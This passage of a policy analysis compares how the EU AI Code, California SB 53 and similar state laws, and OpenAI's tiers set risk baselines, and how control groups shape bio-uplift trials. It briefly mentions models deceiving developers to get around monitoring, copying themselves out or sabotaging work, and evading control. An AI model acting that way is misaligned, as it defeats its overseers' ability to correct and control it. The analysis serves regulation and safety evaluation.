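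CSET criticises the limits on publication, which reduce outside scrutiny. It says companies must publish when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. The exemption is narrower than this suggests, because a comparison with just any model on the market is not enough. Still, a company that relies on the exemption gives the AI Office its argument for similarity and may publish nothing.

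### Why engineers compare a new system with an old one

The European transport principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good") uses the same idea as the Code's rule. An engineer designing a new train control system can compare it with one already in service, without having to decide how many deaths would be acceptable.

This suits AI because nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well. Suppose that an attacker's chance of success rises with a model's capability c according to some unknown function p(c). If the function never decreases, then

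c(new) ≤ c(reference) implies p(new) ≤ p(reference)

whatever the function looks like. If the number of attempts and the harm from each success are also the same, the new model's expected harm is no greater than the reference model's. The provider needs only to rank the two models. Benchmarks can do that cheaply, and the AI Office can repeat them. A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model every few months would otherwise spend scarce expert time on testing abilities that it has already tested.

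The argument assumes that the benchmarks measure every ability that matters and that the safeguards are equally good. It also assumes a similar number of users, since some harms grow with use. The Code lists the number of users among the sources of systemic risk, so a provider should count a large expected increase in users as a relevant difference.

The Code is stricter than GAMAB in one respect, because a provider has to show similarity for each risk separately. It cannot offset a higher risk of bioweapons with a lower risk of cyberattacks. The word "globally" in GAMAB refers to the whole system, which suggests that engineers may offset a slightly worse part with a better one.

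### When the reference model is a poor standard

A comparison with a reference model is reassuring only to the extent that the reference model is known to be safe. Railways have long safety records, but AI models have been in use for a short time, and an uneventful year is weak evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have a 99% chance of causing none in its first year.

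The Code's conditions offer limited assurance. The provider uses its own tiers to determine that the reference model's risks are acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report but need not have approved it. If the provider misjudged those risks, the mistake carries over to every model it compares with the reference model.

Reference models released before July 2025 need not have gone through the Code's process. For example, Anthropic could use Claude Opus 4, although its threshold status was unsettled at release, if there were no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A successor would need comparable safeguards, since weaker ones would be a relevant difference. The exception for older models matters less each year because the newest large models are far too capable to be considered similar to those of mid-2025.

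Small differences can also add up, as with any moving baseline. If a provider treats 2-point benchmark gains as minor and uses each new model as the reference for the next, the eleventh model can be 20 points ahead of the first.

The Code can be read as either permitting or ruling out such a chain. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment process, but the chapter also refers to parts of that process from which a similarly safe model may be exempt. On a strict reading, a model that skipped outside testing has not completed the full process and cannot become a reference, so every comparison leads directly back to a fully assessed model. On a lenient reading, a model with a valid exemption has completed everything required of it, and chains can form. I think the strict reading is better because the Code, by its own terms, is to be interpreted in light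 of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

Even on the lenient reading, the provider has to check each model against its fixed tiers. If the eleventh model in the chain reached a tier that the first had not, the provider would have to apply the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier. This works only if the tiers are close enough together for the gradual increase to cross one.

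A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after an incident reveals a danger that the tests had missed. The provider then has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped parts of the assessment. Unless something else prompts a review, the newer model can stay on the market during that time without outside testing that might show whether it has the same flaw.

### What "state of the art" means in the Code

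The text of the Code does not support reading "state of the art" as GAMAB does, as a level of danger that a new system must not exceed. That reading would let a provider call its model acceptable because it was no more dangerous than the leading models.

The Code uses "state of the art" as a standard for methods and safeguards, not as a level of risk to be matched. Its glossary defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the processes and techniques that providers accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk at a given time. Signatories need state-of-the-art frameworks, model evaluations, risk models and estimates, and state-of-the-art techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities and checking its safeguards. The Code usually requires the safeguards themselves to be "appropriate",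 which the glossary explains in terms of best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

One recital comes closer to comparing results. In it, the signatories agree that if a provider achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means, its method should count as an advance in the state of the art. The comparison is still about which method to use, and an equal result does not make the remaining risk acceptable.

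The two readings differ when a competitor becomes careless. If a rival removes its model's refusals, a provider that measures its risk against that rival will find that its own model adds less risk. Under the Code, the provider's duty does not change, because the best available way of preventing misuse is the same as before. The duty grows when researchers invent a better test, and a material improvement in evaluation methods can oblige the provider to update its report on a model already on sale.

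Providers have some influence over the standard, because best practice depends on what they accept among themselves, and a handful of companies could be slow to recognise an expensive technique. But the state of the art goes beyond best practice and includes research, so outside researchers can raise it without the companies' agreement.

### The exemption for models weaker than open ones

The security duties cover theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A model is exempt from all of them if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Williams and colleagues correctly, but incompletely, read this as permission to compare security risks with open models.

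The exemption covers only "inferior" models, so it is narrower than Google DeepMind's clause, which also covers models about as capable as public ones. A model equal to the best open-weight model still has to meet the Code's security duties. If open-weight models lag by four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a closed model that its developer stopped improving could become exempt within half a year. The chapter does not specify how to treat a model that is weaker overall but better at a particular task, such as hacking.

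The exemption is also broader than its justification, which concerns theft. The security duties include measures, such as sandboxes and checks on training data, against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's computers or sabotage the company's work. A stronger open model does not reduce those dangers. Exempt providers would still have to address loss of control under the rest of the chapter, but they would no longer have to implement the listed protections.

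### Whether a rival's weak safeguards can excuse a provider's own

Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether providers may compare themselves with competitors on the Code's safety measures, which prevent misuse and harmful behaviour. Their doubt carries some weight because one of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the Code as a vice-chair.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the Code's rules on responsibility within companies by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It does not address comparisons with rivals, but lawyers might apply the same method to them. The ordinary meaning of the Code's rules on safety measures neither allows nor forbids such comparisons. The context weighs against them, because the drafters included an exemption based on open models for security but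 none for safety. The purpose also weighs against them, because a provider may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and risks that match a rival's may still be unacceptable.

Two parts of the chapter leave the permissive reading possible but do not make it the more natural one. The chapter concerns risks "stemming from the model", so a company could argue that a danger which exists anyway stems from somewhere else. But two equally dangerous models can both be sources of the same danger. The company could also point out that the chapter recommends gathering information that includes market analysis of other models, but gathering information about a rival is different from being excused by it.

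CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office has since discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with the signatories, on 17 July 2026. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, in the German trade outlet Digital Magazin, the AI Office wrote in its 3 August account of the meeting that it accepts such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The article adds that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for judging whether a rival's model is less safe.

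This guidance was given at a meeting and reported second-hand, and the text of the Code has not changed. If the AI Office holds to the guidance, OpenAI's adjustment clause is more likely to survive than Microsoft's practice of counting open-weight models when it rates a model's danger. OpenAI's clause has conditions attached, while Microsoft's practice is part of every assessment and needs no exceptional circumstances. OpenAI's document on its legal duties omits the clause.

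The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and began using them within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. A company that had used the "similarly safe or safer" rule to skip outside testing would presumably have to defend its choice of reference model in its answer. If the answer is inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself.

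## Absolute harm definitions in California and other state laws

The EU Code leaves each provider to decide how much risk is acceptable and to justify the decision to a regulator. California's legislature instead set a specific threshold of harm in the law. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition.

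### Why a law might name an amount of harm

A rule based on the amount of harm treats an attack as equally serious whichever company's model helped the attacker, and however many other models could have given the same help. If novices succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time with the best open-weight model and 22% of the time with a new one, a rule based on increases in risk counts only the 2-point difference. A rule based on the amount of harm applies to the new model because people using it could carry out an attack that kills hundreds.

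An absolute harm definition also suits a legislature. Legislators can debate whether 50 casualties is the right figure, and voters can follow the debate, but few people outside the field could judge a baseline such as the tools available in 2021. Under an absolute definition, a company need not know what its rivals' models can do, and it cannot improve its legal position by waiting for a rival to release something dangerous.

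A law must define how likely a harm has to be, as well as how large. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no numerical probability. Two developers could agree that their models might contribute to 51 deaths and still disagree about whether the chance was large enough to count.

An absolute harm definition can count the same risk several times. If three companies sell equally capable models and a terrorist could use any of them, each company has to report the whole risk of the attack. This would be a serious flaw in a law that blocked releases, because keeping one of the three models off the market might not save anyone. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not block releases. Duplicate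 reports are a small burden, so an absolute definition suits a disclosure law better than a ban.

### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute to" the harm. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

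- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of more than 50 people counts both deaths and serious injuries. A gas attack that killed 5 people and seriously injured 60 would meet it, but one that killed exactly 50 and injured nobody else would fall one short. Ten separate attacks that killed 20 people each would not meet it either, because harm is not added up across incidents. Falls in share prices do not count toward the $1 billion property damage threshold, even if a cyberattack caused them.

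SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". In its everyday sense, the phrase would cover both of two equally capable models, as would Meta's "material factor". New York's original bill was more demanding. It required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group.

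In SB 53, the legislature specified which alternative sources of information excuse a developer, and other AI models are not among them. The statute does not expressly reject the argument that a contribution is immaterial if the attacker could have used another chatbot, but a court that read "materially" this way would undo the legislature's choice.

California's law defines catastrophic risk by an absolute amount of harm, but it covers only some of the models that could cause that harm. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework. These duties do not apply to an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic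 risk and may need further legislation. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

### The baselines inside the definition

SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already find it "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This sets a pre-AI baseline for information, so a developer need not count the risk that its chatbot will repeat a chemistry textbook. The developer must count the risk in full if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

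The law defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability, and sets no minimum size. The baseline therefore excludes GPT-3, small open-weight models and the AI summaries above search results, whose status is unclear under OpenAI's 2021 baseline. It probably includes specialised protein-design software, which is trained on a narrow kind of data. The baseline has no fixed date, so it rises as people publish new books and web pages but not when companies release new chatbots.

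Chatbots can still raise the baseline indirectly. If a user posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the website is literally a source other than a foundation model, and the next developer could point to it. The legislature could have prevented this by excluding text that a foundation model originally produced, but nobody could have applied that rule reliably, because developers will often be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a page.

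The exclusion's scope depends mostly on the words "substantially similar form". A chatbot that combines facts from thirty papers into one plan for a particular user, or explains why that user's experiment failed, may produce something that exists nowhere else, even if every fact is public. A developer who checked each fact separately with a search engine would exempt too much, because the law requires comparing form as well as content.

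The exclusion comes from the idea of marginal risk. After vetoing an earlier bill, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which advised policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the definition as a way to follow that advice. They reasoned that each listed scenario had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. A search engine might lead someone to a list of the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one. The legislature thus arrived at an absolute figure partly by considering the increase in risk over older tools.

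"Expert-level assistance" sets a human baseline. An assessor compares the model's help with an expert's without subtracting help available from other sources, so a model that advises as well as a specialist qualifies even if several other models do too. The law does not specify what kind of expert to use. A doctoral student and the head of a weapons laboratory would set very different standards, and an expert who can only answer written questions is less useful than one who can watch the work. The baseline can also exclude dangerous models. A model that advises only as well as a competent technician might greatly improve a novice's chances of success, but the definition would not cover it, regardless of how many people could die.

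Incident reporting also depends on a comparison. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must report it only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law does not specify the baseline for the increase, which could be the risk the developer had previously estimated for that model or the risk from a model that does not deceive anyone.

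### Whether the exclusion covers an agent's actions

An AI agent takes actions as well as giving information. Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into a hospital network using a method that researchers published years ago and demands a ransom. Its developer could argue that the agent only output text, that all of this text was available online, and that the risk therefore came from public information. The argument is not absurd, because agents do act by outputting commands.

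However, counting commands as information would remove much of what the definition covers. SB 53 explicitly lists unsupervised cyberattacks, and many cyberattacks reuse known methods, so the exclusion would remove those attacks from the list. The law also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours limiting the exclusion to what people learn from a model. On this reading, no baseline applies to an agent's conduct, so the developer could not excuse the hospital attack by showing that a rival's agent or an old computer virus could have done the same.

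A separate exclusion allows some comparison with existing tools. It covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If an agent only started a ready-made attack program that did everything else, the developer could attribute the harm to the program. An assessor would then have to work out what the program would have done without the agent. If no person decided to launch the attack, the agent's decision to launch it looks like a material contribution, however little code it wrote.

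The exclusion for public information would cover only part of the risk in some biology cases. If an agent follows a published laboratory procedure, orders the materials and operates the equipment, the exclusion would remove the risk of reciting the procedure but not the risk of carrying it out, because ordering materials and operating equipment are not information.

The definition has a larger gap for hacking than any the exclusion creates. If a criminal directs every step of an attack with a model's help, that direction counts as human oversight, which takes the attack off the list. The incident then doesn't count unless the model also escapes someone's control, even if it causes billions of dollars in damage. An earlier draft of the bill would have covered such an attack.

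### From SB 1047 to the final text

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had carried a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm, so a dispute about the baseline could have decided whether a model was released.

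SB 1047 also excluded public information, but only if it was reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". SB 53 does not specify who must be able to find the information, so a fact in an obscure but public thesis might qualify more easily under SB 53. SB 1047 was looser about sources, accepting any except a "covered model", a category that started at $100 million in training costs. A developer could have pointed to a cheaper AI model that gave the same answer. SB 53 does not allow this because the legislature replaced "covered model" with "foundation model".

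The unsigned guide *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the information exclusion means the bill "only includes marginal risks". The bill also excluded harms that the developer's own acts did not cause or materially enable. According to the guide, judges would often have applied this by asking whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. That test would have excused each of two equally capable models, as Meta's test of unique enablement did, because the attacker could have used the other. SB 53 has no such exclusion.

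Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest models and lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier draft of SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk set the harm threshold at more than 100 people and had no exclusions. The draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and its list of dangerous capabilities included both conducting a cyberattack and assisting in one.

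The amendments of 5 September added the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and other software. The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing of the bill to concerns from opponents, including business groups. Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50, however, widened the definition. The change from a "scheme" to a single incident may matter more than either figure. The July wording would easily have covered an AI system that stole small sums from a million people over a year, but a developer could now argue that each theft was a separate incident.

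The July draft included two duties, dropped from the enacted law, that would have made baselines easier to see. A developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons for doing so, and its safety protocol would have had to describe how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The enacted law requires summaries of the assessments and their results, but a company can write such a summary without stating what it compared the model with.

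### New York, Illinois and the federal question

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a higher casualty threshold than California's law. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the original threshold as 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. The amended law concentrates on disclosure. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

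Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, with the same exclusions. Both the Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Text | Harm figure | Causal link | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
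| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage for some harms | "Caused or materially enabled" | Information an ordinary person can reasonably find outside covered models; other software; harm the developer did not cause or materially enable |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 people or $1 billion | "Materially contribute" | None in the definition |
| SB 53 as enacted (2025) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "Materially contribute" | Information public in similar form outside foundation models; lawful federal activity; other software |
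| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and auditors have access to unredacted documents. Auditors would report whether the company had substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. They would not have to judge whether the company's baseline was sensible, but they could find out what baseline it used.

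Congress could override these state definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in 2025 that federal legislators had introduced their own frontier AI bills, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, starting by January 2027. Its remit does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures and exclusions in that definition will probably stay the same unless legislators revisit them.

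### How OpenAI turns the harm figures into tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risk and California's catastrophic risk, and includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

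OpenAI's wording omits serious injuries, so an attack that killed 10 people and maimed 500 would meet California's figure but not OpenAI's. The omission may have no legal effect, because OpenAI gives its figures as examples and also commits to managing catastrophic risks as the California law defines them. Still, an employee who used only the framework's figures would apply a narrower test than the law's.

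To decide how dangerous a model is, OpenAI sorts it into tiers:

| Tier | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor uplift or lower barriers for experts | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods | Completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans |
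| 2 | Meaningful help for novices beyond the tools of 2021 | Substantial uplift for small organisations by removing existing bottlenecks | Broadly equal to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks |
| 3 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects |

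No tier refers to 50 deaths or $1 billion. The baseline on the weapons scale changes with each tier, from search engines, to the tools of 2021, to a description of what the model can do. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, which it considers easier to address by monitoring use after release.

Like most developers, OpenAI bases its thresholds on abilities it can test, as SB 53 allows. It also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not publish the probability at which the risk stops being acceptable, so readers cannot see how a tier relates to the harm figures.

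One thing the tiers leave out is the number of people who try. Suppose that model A raises a group's chance of a successful attack from 2% to 6%, and that 10 groups use it. Model B raises the chance only from 2% to 3%, but 100 groups use it. If all of these groups would have tried anyway, then

added successful attacks = number of groups × increase in each group's chance

model A: 10 × 0.04 = 0.4

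model B: 100 × 0.01 = 1

If every success would kill more than 50 people, model B is more dangerous than model A by California's measure. But an assessor might call model B's effect "minor uplift" and place it in Tier 1, while placing model A in Tier 2.

The tiers also depend on who uses the model. For weapons, Tier 2 covers models that help novices, and Tier 3 covers models that help experts develop novel threats. A model that helps experts make a known pathogen faster fits neither description, and Tier 1 includes models that lower barriers for experts. SB 53 covers expert-level assistance to anyone, so a model in OpenAI's lowest tier could pose a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, by helping terrorists with some scientific training.

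Tier 2 has no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, although SB 53 lists them. OpenAI explains that the information needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. This is a strong reason to leave out nuclear weapons but a weaker one for radiological devices, which spread radioactive material and need no fissile material.

OpenAI's baseline for information can be stricter or more lenient than California's. If someone publishes a dangerous procedure openly in 2025, SB 53 exempts a model that repeats it in similar form, but the model may still exceed OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. If the procedure has been in an expensive subscription database since 2020, OpenAI's baseline assumes a novice has "unlimited access" to it, so the model adds nothing. It is unclear whether California would treat a subscription database as publicly accessible.

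A rival's model could lower an OpenAI model's cybersecurity rating, because Tier 2 still refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date. This cannot happen under SB 53, which counts an unsupervised attack regardless of what other agents can do.

These mismatches could create legal trouble for a company that reports its tiers as if they were the statutory test. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a model below a company's Tier 2 could still pose a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That defence would be much easier to make if the company had published its baseline next to its conclusion.

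## How the control group shapes uplift experiments

To test whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, a developer can give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do a task. The people without the model are the control group, and whatever the researchers let them use becomes the baseline.

### How an uplift experiment works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to the AI group or the control group. If volunteers could choose, the most motivated might all pick the AI group, and the comparison would reflect their motivation as well as the model's help. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance and by access to the model.

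The researchers also decide what the control group may use. Most allow the internet and ban AI tools. The time limit also affects the control group's results, since a person with a search engine does better in four days than in two. Both groups get the same task, and the graders should not know which group produced each piece of work.

Careful researchers register a primary endpoint, the one outcome that will count as the main finding, before they see any results. If a model gives no uplift, a team that measures 20 outcomes can still expect one, on average, to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so an outcome picked afterwards is weaker evidence.

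An uplift estimate should include a confidence interval. If 5 of 100 people succeed in the control group and 10 of 100 succeed with the model, the ratio is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. The data are consistent with either a model that slightly hinders people or one that multiplies their success rate fivefold. The interval's width depends mainly on how many people succeed, so tasks that almost everyone fails need very large trials.

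### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. They received objectives and safety training but no protocols.

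The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, online textbooks, databases and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but not post, and they had no email or messaging. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The AI group also got GPT-5 when OpenAI released it during the trial. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, so neither group started out more familiar with them.

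The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the control group's is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is too wide to show that the models gave no help. It still includes the improvement the researchers had planned for, which was slightly more than a doubling of the success rate, from 18.8% without AI to 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, whom the researchers surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

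The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The main analysis counts the 25 others as failures. This is safer because the people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random sample.

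Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get more information from the few successes. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. This analysis was post hoc, so it has less weight than the registered endpoint. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

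The trial shows the risk of estimating a baseline from expert opinion. The control group did far worse than expected on the core sequence but much better than expected at growing cells, a skill that people supposedly learn only from a mentor. If a developer had tested only people with AI and used the experts' guess of 12% as the baseline for the core sequence, the 5.2% success rate would have led it to conclude that the models more than halved a novice's chances.

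Hong and colleagues caution that their figures are not a worst case. The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and newer models may help more. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, was one of the two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

### Anthropic's trials and the figures that trigger concern

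Earlier trials mostly tested plans on paper. In 2024, the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams that used only the internet and those of teams that also used a language model. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and participants with GPT-4 scored slightly but not significantly higher. Meta found no significant advantage for Llama 3 over the internet. The control groups in all three trials had ordinary internet access.

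Anthropic has published the longest series since then, reporting the results in the system cards that accompany its models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, Anthropic was the only one of the seven with such a trial in July 2025.

In tests reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, so the Claude groups scored 1.70 and 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the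 risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. It considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4 (100 ÷ 25), which is below the upper line. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, also could not be reached if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since that would require a score of 105%. On that reading, either line can be reached only if the control group scores 20% or less.

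A small change in the control group's score could have put Opus 4 above the lower line of 2.8. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9 instead of 2.53. Anthropic gives the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without explaining what the ± 13% represents. If it is the standard deviation among nine people, the interval around 2.53 runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, and 2.8 is well inside it.

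A ratio of scores also doesn't measure how much more often participants succeed. Anthropic reported that every participant's plan contained critical failures, mistakes serious enough to ruin it. If so, the success rate was zero with and without Claude, and the figure of 2.53 compares the scores of failed plans. A better plan may still matter if the attacker can fix the remaining mistakes, but the score does not measure how likely that is.

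In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a harder trial, in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic had registered two warning signs in advance: a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The group with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, which was 1.97 times the internet-only control group's score, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. The ratio implies that the control group scored about 0.339. A control score of about 0.334 would have raised the ratio to 2.

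The Claude Opus 4.5 trial lasted four days, and an earlier one with Claude Opus 4 lasted two. The control group did better with the extra time. The published ratios imply a score of about 0.27 after two days and 0.34 after four. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the control group from the same trial, which is right because the participants using the model also had more time. If it had used the two-day control group, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4.

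Nobody knows which time limit best represents a real attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novices assumes attackers who have funding and up to a year. The weapon-planning trial gave participants two days and, as far as the card shows, access to the internet as it was in 2025. Over a year, the ratio might shrink if the control group caught up, or grow if it stayed stuck.

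By February 2026, when the card for Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic had changed the warning sign for the virus protocol from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles people meet in a laboratory. This threshold is absolute, so the control group no longer affects it. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures, far too many to meet either threshold.

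The change may have mattered for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's card for that model, published in April 2026, includes two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, people who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures on the protocol, which would have crossed the line of 4.5 but not 1.8.

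The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A ratio from an uplift trial is quantitative, but it changes whenever the control group's score does. The count of critical failures doesn't depend on a control group, but it also doesn't measure uplift, since experts without the model might also write protocols with few failures.

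Governments also test models, but with less published detail. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists the UK AI Security Institute among the outside organisations that tested the model before release, in areas including biological weapons. The card gives no figures from that work, so readers cannot tell whether the institute used a control group.

### Novices answering difficult questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47, who had science or programming backgrounds, each worked under one condition. Participants working with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's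 Claude models.

AI users had an overall accuracy of about 17%, against about 5% for people limited to the internet. The researchers describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates differ more as success becomes more common. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group was 1.25 times as likely as the control group to succeed at growing cells, while the odds ratio for the same result is about 1.8. If one team reports an odds ratio and another reports a ratio of success rates, the difference between their figures comes partly from the choice of measure.

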